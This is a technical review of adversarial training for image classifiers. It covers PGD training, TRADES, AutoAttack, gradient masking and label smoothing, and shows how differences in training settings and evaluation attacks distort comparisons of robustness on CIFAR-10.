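# How training settings and implementation details change adversarial training results

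## What adversarial training is and how its results are measured

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually an image classifier, to resist small input changes chosen by an attacker to make it fail. Researchers call an image altered this way an adversarial example. Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Networks with only ordinary training resist these attacks very badly. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked a standard network for photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255, which is hard to see. The attack needed three steps to make the network misclassify the median image.

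*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version of adversarial training that later papers use as their baseline. This method is plain PGD training, labeled PGD-AT in many tables, and dozens of papers have since proposed improvements on it. Judging those improvements requires knowing something about what the method optimizes and how people test the result.

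### The objective and the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small over pairs of an image $x$ and its label $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Mądry and colleagues put a maximum inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{S}=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\}$$

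Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\delta$ is the largest absolute change to any single value, so the attacker may change every pixel value at once, but none by more than $\epsilon$. The inner maximization finds an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network against that attack.

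Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size (it is NP-hard), so everything rests on an approximation. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random $\delta^{(0)}$ inside $\mathcal{S}$ and repeats

$$\delta^{(k+1)}=\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{(k)},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

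where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}$ returns the perturbation to the nearest allowed point. (The name is a little off, since the attack climbs the loss.) For the $\ell_\infty$ set the projection is just clipping.

In one training update with common values, $\epsilon=8/255$, $\alpha=2/255$ and 10 steps, the program draws a batch of, for example, 128 images and gives each pixel value a random offset between −8 and +8 levels. Suppose a value starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, so it can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and its random offset is +5. The program runs the network forward, computes the loss, and runs backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If the gradient at this pixel is positive, the offset rises to +7. If it is positive again at the next step, the offset would rise to +9, but clipping reduces it to +8. A negative gradient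 at the following step would lower it to +6. Each step also changes all the other values in the image, each in the direction given by the sign of its own gradient. Ten steps of 2 levels add up to 20, enough to cross the whole allowed interval of 16. Implementations also keep the altered pixel within the valid range of brightness, a condition that *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes in its definition of the allowed set.

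The program updates the weights $\theta$ only after it has computed the ten-step perturbation. It holds the perturbation fixed, computes the cross-entropy on the perturbed images, and takes one ordinary gradient step on $\theta$. It then discards the perturbations and draws the next batch. Each update takes eleven forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

The theoretical case for training on PGD examples rests on Danskin's theorem, a classical result which implies that the gradient at an exact inner maximum is a valid descent direction for the whole objective. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions fail here, because the networks are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so they rely on experiments. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final loss values clustered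 tightly, with no outliers far above the rest. The loss on adversarial examples also fell steadily during training. The clustering is decent evidence that other methods that follow the gradient of the same loss would struggle to beat PGD, but it doesn't show what an attack with a different loss, or with no gradient at all, would find.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is related to PGD but takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. A number after PGD is the step count, so PGD-20 takes 20 steps.

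### TRADES

The best-known rival to plain PGD training is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting the error under attack into two parts. Some images the network gets wrong even when nobody has touched them. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the boundary between classes that an allowed perturbation can carry them over. TRADES has a term for each. In the notation of Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, the loss on one image is

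$$L_{\mathrm{TRADES}} = L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities, $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is cross-entropy and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The cross-entropy term sees only the clean image. The divergence term penalizes any allowed perturbation that moves the prediction, right or wrong, and makes no use of the label. This changes the attack inside training as well: PGD now climbs the divergence. At $\delta=0$ the divergence is zero and so is its gradient, which is why Zhang and colleagues start from a tiny random perturbation.

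The number $\beta$ (written $1/\lambda$ in the original) sets how heavily TRADES penalizes predictions that change when the input is perturbed. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network at ten values of $\beta$ and attacked each result with PGD-20. At $\beta=0.1$ the network classified 91.31% of clean images correctly and 26.53% of attacked ones. At $\beta=1$ the figures were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at $\beta=5$ they were 81.72% and 50.64%. TRADES can therefore produce models with very different balances of clean accuracy and robustness, depending on the $\beta$ chosen. A paper that compares two methods on robustness alone, when one gives up more clean accuracy than the other, can find a difference that a change of $\beta$ would have produced.

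### CIFAR-10 and the networks

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* divides them into 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, so one percentage point of test accuracy is 100 images. The standard limit is $\epsilon=8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Some papers, including Zhang and colleagues', use 0.031, which is very slightly smaller and so slightly easier to withstand.

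The networks nearly always come from the ResNet family. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced its building block, in which a few layers learn a correction $\mathcal{F}$ and a shortcut adds the block's input back in, giving $y=\mathcal{F}(x)+x$. ResNet-18 is a small member with 18 layers. *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) widened the layers and introduced the notation WRN-n-k, for n convolutional layers and k times the basic width. WRN-34-10, the network in many of the comparisons, has blocks of 160, 320 and 640 channels instead of the basic 16, 32 and 64. Gowal and colleagues report 36 million parameters for WRN-28-10 and 267 million for WRN-70-16.

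Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. With ordinary training, a ResNet-18 reaches 93.02% on CIFAR-10 and a WRN-28-10 about 96%, according to reference figures collected in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' wide network scored 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Bunzel looked at 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced. For the 41 models whose exact architecture had a known accuracy under ordinary training, clean accuracy was on average 7.92 points lower than that figure.

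The experimental setup has changed little in nearly a decade. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still tests ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 against PGD and the AutoAttack suite described below.

### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Checking every perturbation is infeasible for the same reason that computing the inner maximum is, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The attack may miss a perturbation that would cause an error, so the true robust accuracy is equal to or lower than the measured one. A reported robust accuracy therefore means little unless the attack is named.

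Mądry and colleagues' results show how much the choice of attack matters. The same CIFAR-10 network, tested at the same $\epsilon$, kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. This ten-point spread is larger than most of the improvements that later papers report.

Adding steps does not always make an attack stronger. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD with a fixed step size often ends up cycling between the same few points on the edge of the allowed set, after which further steps don't help. A worse failure is gradient masking, in which the model has no useful gradients for the attack to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on some form of it. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.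 Plain PGD training, which was among the nine, held up. The paper also lists symptoms of gradient masking, such as a one-step attack beating a multi-step one, or an attack without access to the gradient beating one that has it.

Masking can arise from something as dull as the scale of a network's outputs. Let $z_i$ be the network's raw scores (logits) and $p_i$ the probabilities computed from them. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

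$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{CE}} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Multiplying all the scores by a large constant leaves every decision the same, but $p_y$ goes to 1 and the other probabilities go to 0. Both parts of the gradient then shrink until computer arithmetic rounds them to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model in this state. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and it appeared to keep 79.67% under a strong cross-entropy attack, but other attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the scores by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

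Milder gradient masking also occurs unintentionally in adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with MART, a variant loss that treats misclassified images differently from the rest, and measured robust accuracy of 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks. A new loss can change how well the gradient guides the attack as well as how robust the model is, and comparisons based on a weak attack cannot separate the two effects.

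### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers would no longer tune the attack used to test their own defense. It combines four attacks, with every setting fixed in advance.

Two of them are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. This Auto-PGD begins with a step of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. One version climbs cross-entropy. The other climbs a loss that Croce and Hein designed against the scaling problem, the difference of logits ratio:

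$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}=\frac{\max_{j\neq y} z_j \,-\, z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes numerator and denominator alike, so the ratio stays put. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.

The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within $\epsilon$. The last, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's output scores, not gradients, so masked gradients cannot affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

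Combining attacks helps because each one performs badly on some models. In Croce and Hein's tests, the robust accuracy measured with the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD was up to 89 points higher than with the best attack on the same model. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but under 12 for the DLR version of Auto-PGD. On 48 of 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. On the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of the paper's.

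AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but the bound looks fairly tight for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Gowal and colleagues ran a different and heavier combination of attacks on two models from the AutoAttack leaderboard and measured robust accuracies of 53.38% and 59.47%, compared with 53.42% and 59.53% under AutoAttack. Differences of 0.04 and 0.06 points are too small to explain a one-point gap between results.

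### The settings around the method

A method such as TRADES specifies the loss, but researchers must also choose other training settings, a few of which come up repeatedly.

Weight decay pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each update. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that most of the papers they surveyed set its strength to 1e-4, 2e-4 or 5e-4. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, and the schedule sets when that rate falls and when training ends. By default, Pang and colleagues start with a rate of 0.1, divide it by ten after 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and again after 105, and stop at 110. Gowal and colleagues train for 200 epochs and cut the rate after epochs 100 and 150.

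Batch normalization is a layer that rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread. To do this, it uses the mean and spread of the current batch in train mode, and running averages from earlier batches in eval mode. The attack also runs the network to make adversarial examples, and papers differ in which mode they use for this step.

Label smoothing moves a fixed share of the target probability from the correct class to the other classes. With a share of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the target is 0.9 for the correct class, and the other nine classes split the remaining 0.1.

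Results also depend on which checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, researchers evaluate. Robust test accuracy can peak well before training ends (robust overfitting), so the last checkpoint and the best one may score quite differently. The images used to select the best checkpoint matter too. Gowal and colleagues use 1,024 images that they keep separate from both the training and test sets.

Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% robust accuracy under PGD-20 for their WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES, against 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model, which used plain PGD training. Under AutoAttack, a much better test, the figures are 53.08% and 44.04%, so a weak attack does not explain the lead of about nine points. But the TRADES model was trained for 76 epochs and the other for 200, so the loss may account for all of the lead or only some of it. Most later claims concern far smaller margins,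 and a one-point gain could also come from differences in training rather than the method itself.

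## Methods of 2018 to 2020 were compared under different training settings

Unequal training, such as 76 epochs for TRADES against 200 for Mądry's network, was common in this literature. Mądry and colleagues had released their code and invited other researchers to attack their CIFAR-10 network, so anyone with a new method could use that network as a baseline without retraining it, either by quoting its published robust accuracy or by running an attack on it. The baseline therefore kept its 2017 settings, while each new method had its own. Copying the old settings also required looking beyond the main text of Mądry's paper, which describes the training attack (7 steps of 2 levels), the network, and the random crops and flips of the images, but gives no learning rate, number of epochs or weight decay.

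In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test every network with the same attack, though the networks' training settings still differed. They tested the original networks where they could get them and otherwise retrained them with the released code. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 15 of the 24 other networks scored below Mądry's 44.04%. Some of these came from methods meant to reduce the computation needed for training, but others came from defenses claimed to have record robustness. Nine networks scored higher, three of which had used extra images or pre-training. The best of the remaining six scored 53.42% using plain PGD training, with a different recipe and a network twice as wide, rather than a new method.

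### Plain training catches up with TRADES

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained that network for *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They found that robust test accuracy peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and they kept the weights from the peak. In their closest comparison with TRADES, plain PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy under the PGD-20 attack from the TRADES code, against the 56.6% published for TRADES. They concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all the recent gains over plain PGD training.

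Pang and colleagues saw a problem with this explanation: TRADES already stopped early. Its code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and ends training at epoch 76. Early stopping could help explain why TRADES beat Mădry's network, which trained for the full 200 epochs, but not why it failed to beat Rice's. Either the TRADES loss gave no advantage or something else was helping the plain method. (The early stop is easy to miss. As Rice and colleagues mention in a footnote, the TRADES paper describes 100 epochs, with cuts at 75 and 90, and only the code stops at 76.)

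A second oddity was that Rice's plain training seemed to beat Mądry's even without early stopping. Both ran for 200 epochs with batches of 128 images and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and was cut at epochs 100 and 150. Rice's final weights had 48.6% robust accuracy and Mądry's had 45.8%. Pang and colleagues describe Rice's results as much higher, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because Rice's accuracy was measured with PGD-10 and Mądry's with the longer PGD-20. The evidence for the oddity involving TRADES is stronger.

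### Differences between the two codebases

Pang and colleagues then compared the code behind the two results. They found three differences that have nothing to do with the choice of loss:

| Setting | TRADES code | Rice and colleagues' code |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2e-4 | 5e-4 |
| Start of the training attack | Gaussian noise, very close to the clean image | Uniform noise, anywhere within the limit |
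| Batch-normalization mode during the attack | eval | train |

In their experiments, switching between the two sets of settings could change robust accuracy by about five points. The result of Rice's comparison of plain training with TRADES had depended on a difference of 1.1 points.

The starting points differ more than they appear to in the table. The Gaussian noise in TRADES has a standard deviation of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of one level out of 255, whereas the uniform start moves a pixel value by 4 levels on average. From either start, ten steps of about 2 levels can reach both edges of the allowed interval, so the starting point may be the least important of the three differences. Pang and colleagues did not test it separately.

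Rice and colleagues trained TRADES with its own public code to rule out differences in implementation. According to the notes published with their code, *robust overfitting* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), they changed only its learning-rate schedule. This avoided any mistake in rewriting TRADES, but it also kept the code's other settings, including a weight decay of 2e-4, while their plain PGD training used 5e-4.

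There were also smaller mismatches. Rice and colleagues used a slightly stronger PGD attack than the one in the TRADES code, which lowered their plain-training result from 57.7% to 56.8%. This drop of 0.9 points is nearly as large as plain training's lead over the published TRADES figure, but that figure was measured with the weaker attack. Rice and colleagues also say their architecture is the same as that of TRADES but give its depth as 28 layers, while Pang and colleagues list the TRADES network as WRN-34-10.

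In the slides for a talk on their study, Pang and colleagues compare three papers that disagreed about whether TRADES or plain PGD training was better. TRADES did better in the original TRADES paper, which used a weight decay of 2e-4 for both methods. PGD training did better in Rice's paper, which used 5e-4 for PGD training and 2e-4 for TRADES. TRADES did better again when Gowal and colleagues used 5e-4 for both. Pang and colleagues conclude that nobody was wrong. The differences in weight decay are consistent with all three results, but the comparisons also differed in other settings, including the number of epochs, so they can't isolate its effect.

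### The settings of 21 methods

The problem went well beyond two codebases. Pang and colleagues went through tens of papers on adversarial training and listed the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 methods, taking them from the papers or from the code itself. Counting the entries in their list gives this picture:

| Setting | Most common choice | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Starting learning rate | 0.1 (14 methods) | 0.01 (3); 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3 (1 each); a cycle between 0 and 0.2 (1) |
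| Epochs | 200 (8) | From 30 to 300 |
| Batch size | 128 (11) | 256 (5); 32, 50, 60 or 200 (5 in all) |
| Weight decay | 2e-4 (9) | 5e-4 (8); 1e-4 (4) |
| Early stopping | None (17) | Of training (2); of the attack within training (2) |
| Warm-up | None (17) | Of the learning rate (2); of the perturbation size (2) |

Warm-up means starting a setting near zero and raising it over the first epochs. Stopping the attack early means taking fewer PGD steps on some images, which is different from ending training early.

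Only two of the other 20 methods match Mądry's on every setting in the list. The eight methods with 200 epochs use different learning rate schedules: five cut the rate at epochs 100 and 150, one at 60 and 90, one at 80, 140 and 180, and one lowers it smoothly along a cosine curve. Epochs and batch size together determine how many times training updates the weights. With 50,000 training images, the combinations in the list range from 30 epochs in batches of 128, which make about 12,000 updates, to 200 epochs in batches of 50, which make 200,000. The 200,000 updates belong to an earlier method by Pang and some of the same colleagues, which also used the lowest learning rate and the lowest weight decay.

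Training settings can make a method look worse than it is as easily as they can make it look better. Pang and colleagues stress the first problem, arguing that a benchmark that only tests released code or weights will underrate methods that work but were trained with badly chosen settings.

### Changing one setting at a time

To measure how much these differences in settings mattered, Pang and colleagues modified Rice's code and set a default recipe. It uses plain PGD training with ten attack steps of 2/255, batches of 128, a weight decay of 5e-4, no label smoothing, and train-mode batch normalization during the attack. The optimizer is stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which adds a share of earlier updates to each new one. Training follows their usual 110-epoch schedule.

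From this base they changed one factor at a time:

- early stopping of the attack, and warm-up
- batch size, optimizer and weight decay
- label smoothing and batch-normalization mode
- activation function and network architecture

Most of the tests use ResNet-18, WRN-34-10 or both. The results for each training run come from the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. They include its clean accuracy, its accuracy under PGD-10 and, in most cases, its accuracy under AutoAttack. The PGD-10 test attacks each image from five random starts, which makes it somewhat harder to withstand than an attack from a single start.

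With the default recipe, ResNet-18 reached 82.52% clean accuracy, 53.58% under PGD-10 and 48.51% under AutoAttack. WRN-34-10 reached 86.07%, 56.60% and 52.19%. Its AutoAttack accuracy is about eight points above that of Mądry's network, which has the same width and training method. It is less than one point below that of the original TRADES network, which was tested with a very slightly smaller perturbation.

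Choosing the checkpoint by PGD-10 could favor settings that help only against PGD-10. The AutoAttack column helps detect this. In one test on WRN-34-10, stopping the training attack early lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points under PGD-10 but by 2.4 points under AutoAttack.

Changing one setting at a time from a single recipe shows its effect only with that recipe's other settings, and settings can interact. Several activation functions, for example, did much worse with the default weight decay, so Pang and colleagues tested those at a tenth of its value. They also combined some of the more promising changes and found that the gains did not simply add up. Most of their results have no measure of chance variation. They did train TRADES on WRN-34-10 five times with different random seeds, and the AutoAttack results had standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.24 points at the two perturbation limits.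 Differences of a few tenths of a point elsewhere in the study are therefore weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

According to the paper, the retrained TRADES network differed from the original only in weight decay. But according to the code page, it also trained for 110 epochs, compared with 76 for the original.

Pang and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets or other forms of adversarial training. They repeated some tests with TRADES and two faster training methods, and the main patterns held. Those tests all used CIFAR-10, so the doubt about other datasets remained.

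### The same problem in 2026

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, describe a "crisis of comparability" among methods that reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, usually by replacing the multi-step attack with a single-step one. They attribute this to differences in architecture, training length, optimizer, schedule and augmentation, and to the use of generated images. To fix this, they reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each three times with the same recipe, using ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

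The common recipe includes label smoothing and weight averaging, which means evaluating a running average of the weights instead of the latest ones. These settings can help one method more than another, even though Pan and Yao argue that they give no method an advantage because every method gets them. The results also include plain PGD training twice, once labeled as having weight averaging and once not, although the stated recipe applies it to everything. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the version with averaging scores 50.49% and the other 44.33%. The best single-step method scores 50.10%, nearly six points above the version without averaging and slightly below the version with it.

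## Label smoothing and soft labels: real robustness or misleading gradients? (2019 onward)

Label smoothing, one of the settings in Pan and Yao's common recipe, is easy to add, but its effect on robustness is hard to evaluate because it changes the scores from which PGD computes its gradients. A higher robust accuracy may therefore be partly due to gradient masking. In 2019 several papers reported that smoothing made networks robust without any adversarial examples in training, but nearly all of that robustness disappeared under stronger attacks. Adding smoothing to adversarial training gives a much smaller gain, most of which remains under stronger attacks.

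### Smoothing as a replacement for adversarial training

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, started from a question about what adversarial training does to a network's raw scores. If the scores changed linearly with the image, the smallest perturbation that lets a wrong class $j$ overtake the correct class $y$ would be

$$\epsilon_L=\frac{z_y-z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_j\|_1}$$

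The numerator is the gap between the two scores, and the denominator is how fast an attacker who changes every pixel can close that gap. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training narrows the gap but shrinks the denominator much more. They tried to get the same effect by narrowing the gap directly, using label smoothing or logit squeezing, which penalizes large scores.

Neither label smoothing nor random noise worked alone. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, networks trained with only label smoothing had 0% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Adding strong random noise to the training images raised one of them to 77%. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-10 trained with logit squeezing and noise reached 52.30% under PGD-20 and 90.49% on clean images, compared with 45.84% and 87.25% for Mądry's adversarially trained network. But with 1,000 PGD steps, its robust accuracy fell to 40.94%. Shafahi and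 colleagues called this a slight decrease, though they acknowledged that their network was less robust than Mądry's against such attacks.

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, showed that label smoothing is equivalent to adding a penalty to ordinary cross-entropy. When a share $\alpha$ of the target probability moves to the other classes, the penalty is $\alpha$ times the gap between the correct class's score and the average score of the other classes. They reported that smoothing was competitive with PGD training, but their PGD training used only three attack steps, and they did not run it on their CIFAR-10 ResNet because it took too long. They acknowledged in a footnote that more iterations of one of their attacks would have broken that ResNet.

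Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, got more than 40% accuracy under PGD-10 from label smoothing alone. A smoothing value of just 0.01 raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%, an increase they could not explain.

### Stronger attacks remove the gain

There was already evidence against logit squeezing. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) had tested it, combined with noise, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit. Under 10-step PGD, the squeezed network had 27.0% accuracy and an adversarially trained one had 16.0%. With 400 larger steps and 100 random restarts, the squeezed network's accuracy fell to 1.7%, below the adversarially trained network's 6.7%.

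Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, did the same for label smoothing. They trained a WRN-34-10 on clean images only, with the amount of smoothing that gave the highest accuracy under PGD-20, and compared it with plain PGD training:

| Attack at 8/255 | Smoothing only | Plain PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
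| PGD-20 | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD-20, loss based on the score gap | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD-20 from 20 deliberately varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD examples made on an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

The smoothed network showed two of the symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. The one-step attack was more effective than PGD-20, and so were adversarial examples made on a different network, without access to the smoothed network's gradients. With varied starting points, the attack succeeded on almost every image.

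### How a smaller gap can mislead PGD

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the targets. With ten classes, if a share $s$ of the target probability is taken from the correct class and split equally among the other nine, this happens when the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by $\ln\big(9(1-s)/s\big)$. The gap is 4.4 for $s=0.1$ and 0.75 for $s=0.81$, the share Fu and colleagues used. They found scores between about −0.08 and 0.7 in the network trained with this smoothing, compared with −5 to 15 without smoothing.

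Small gaps change the direction of the attack as well as the size of the gradient. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the earlier formula for the cross-entropy gradient is the same as

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{CE}}=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each term pulls the image toward one wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. When the gaps are large, the highest-scoring wrong class usually has nearly all the weight. When they are small, the weights are similar, and the combined pull may lead toward a class that the attacker cannot reach.

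Take a single pixel value with an offset $\delta$ between −8 and +8 levels, a correct class A, and two wrong classes with

$$z_B-z_A=-0.24+0.04\,\delta,\qquad z_C-z_A=-0.70-0.07\,\delta$$

B overtakes A at $\delta=+6$, which is within the limit, but C would overtake A only at $\delta=-10$, which is outside it. At $\delta=0$ the pull toward B is proportional to $0.04\,e^{-0.24}\approx0.031$ and the pull toward C to $0.07\,e^{-0.70}\approx0.035$, so PGD decreases $\delta$. The pull toward C then grows, and the attack gets stuck at the limit, $\delta=-8$, with A still ahead.

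Now multiply all the scores by ten. Both boundaries stay exactly where they were, but the pulls at $\delta=0$ become $0.4\,e^{-2.4}\approx0.036$ and $0.7\,e^{-7}\approx0.0006$. PGD moves up and finds the error. The network with small scores is no more robust, but it looks robust to an attack that starts at zero. (This is the reverse of the problem that Croce and Hein found, where very large scores made the gradient vanish.)

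With the small scores, PGD finds the error from any start above about +0.9. Of uniformly random starts, 44% fall in that range, so ten restarts would nearly always find the error.

Competing pulls can't be the whole explanation. With a loss that considers only the strongest wrong class, an attack would move straight toward B in this example, yet Fu and colleagues' network kept 74.10% accuracy against PGD-20 with such a loss. The way the scores vary around each image must also send the attack in the wrong direction. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that it could have many local maxima in networks trained with logit squeezing. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes a full step toward one of these maxima even when the slope is very slight.

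### Which checks reveal the problem

Some common checks miss misleading gradients. Shafahi and colleagues removed the perturbation limit and confirmed that PGD then reduced accuracy to 0%. They also plotted the loss around eight images and saw nothing irregular. Their network passed both checks but still lost 11 points of accuracy when the attack ran for 1,000 steps.

Withstanding a single black-box attack is weak evidence of robustness, because these attacks, which don't use the gradients of the network under test, vary a lot in strength. One of Shafahi and colleagues' smoothed networks kept 72% accuracy on PGD examples made on an adversarially trained network, while Fu and colleagues' kept only 8% on examples made on an ordinary one. The two smoothed networks also differed in other ways, including the use of noise, but the network used to make the examples probably matters a lot. An attack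 that estimates gradients from output scores left Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy, while PGD with large steps and 10,000 restarts reduced it to 5.0%.

AutoAttack is a better default. Its targeted loss aims at one wrong class at a time, which largely avoids conflicting gradients toward different wrong classes, and it includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Running PGD with many more steps and restarts also helps, since a large further drop in robust accuracy shows that the first estimate was too high.

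### Smoothing added to adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the effect of label smoothing, because the network also has to classify perturbed images correctly. How much gradient masking remains seems to depend on the strength of the training attack. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 with a single-step attack after a very large random perturbation. Without smoothing, it had about 0% accuracy under PGD-20. Heavy smoothing raised this to about 75%, which they attribute to gradient masking. When they replaced the single step with ten, as in plain PGD training, the masking effect fell sharply.

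Pang and colleagues varied the amount of smoothing in plain PGD training, with everything else at their default recipe:

| Smoothing | ResNet-18, PGD-10 | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-34-10, PGD-10 | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.58% | 48.51% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 0.1 | 54.04% | 48.76% | 56.88% | 52.74% |
| 0.2 | 54.22% | 49.20% | 57.31% | 53.00% |
| 0.3 | 54.34% | 49.24% | 57.55% | 52.70% |
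| 0.4 | 54.13% | 48.83% | 57.63% | 52.71% |

With label smoothing of 0.2, the gains under PGD-10 and AutoAttack are close, at 0.64 and 0.69 points on ResNet-18 and 0.71 and 0.81 on WRN-34-10. With 0.4, WRN-34-10 gains 1.03 points under PGD-10 but only 0.52 under AutoAttack, and ResNet-18 gains 0.55 and 0.32. About half of the apparent improvement from heavy smoothing is therefore specific to PGD-10, the weaker attack. Someone tuning WRN-34-10 with PGD-10 would choose 0.4, even though 0.2 does better under AutoAttack.

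Clean accuracy stayed within 0.25 points of that of the unsmoothed networks. Pang and colleagues also used RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class. The best accuracy under this attack was 0.37 points higher with smoothing than without it on ResNet-18 and 0.93 points higher on WRN-34-10, which also suggests that part of the gain is real. Pang and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps by bringing the network's confidence closer to its accuracy. Near-certainty in every prediction is hard to justify for a network that classifies 80% to 85% of clean images correctly.

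The gains are small enough for chance to matter. All four smoothed runs of each network are compared with the same unsmoothed run, so an unlucky baseline would make all four look better. If these runs vary about as much as Pang and colleagues' repeated TRADES runs, a gain of 0.7 or 0.8 is probably not noise, but the differences between smoothing levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 may well be.

The benefit also depends on the rest of the training setup. With a smooth activation function instead of the usual one, label smoothing of 0.1 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.70% to 53.01% on WRN-34-10, but only from 53.64% to 53.66% on the wider WRN-34-20. Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark nevertheless uses 0.4 for every method, the highest value that Pang and colleagues tested.

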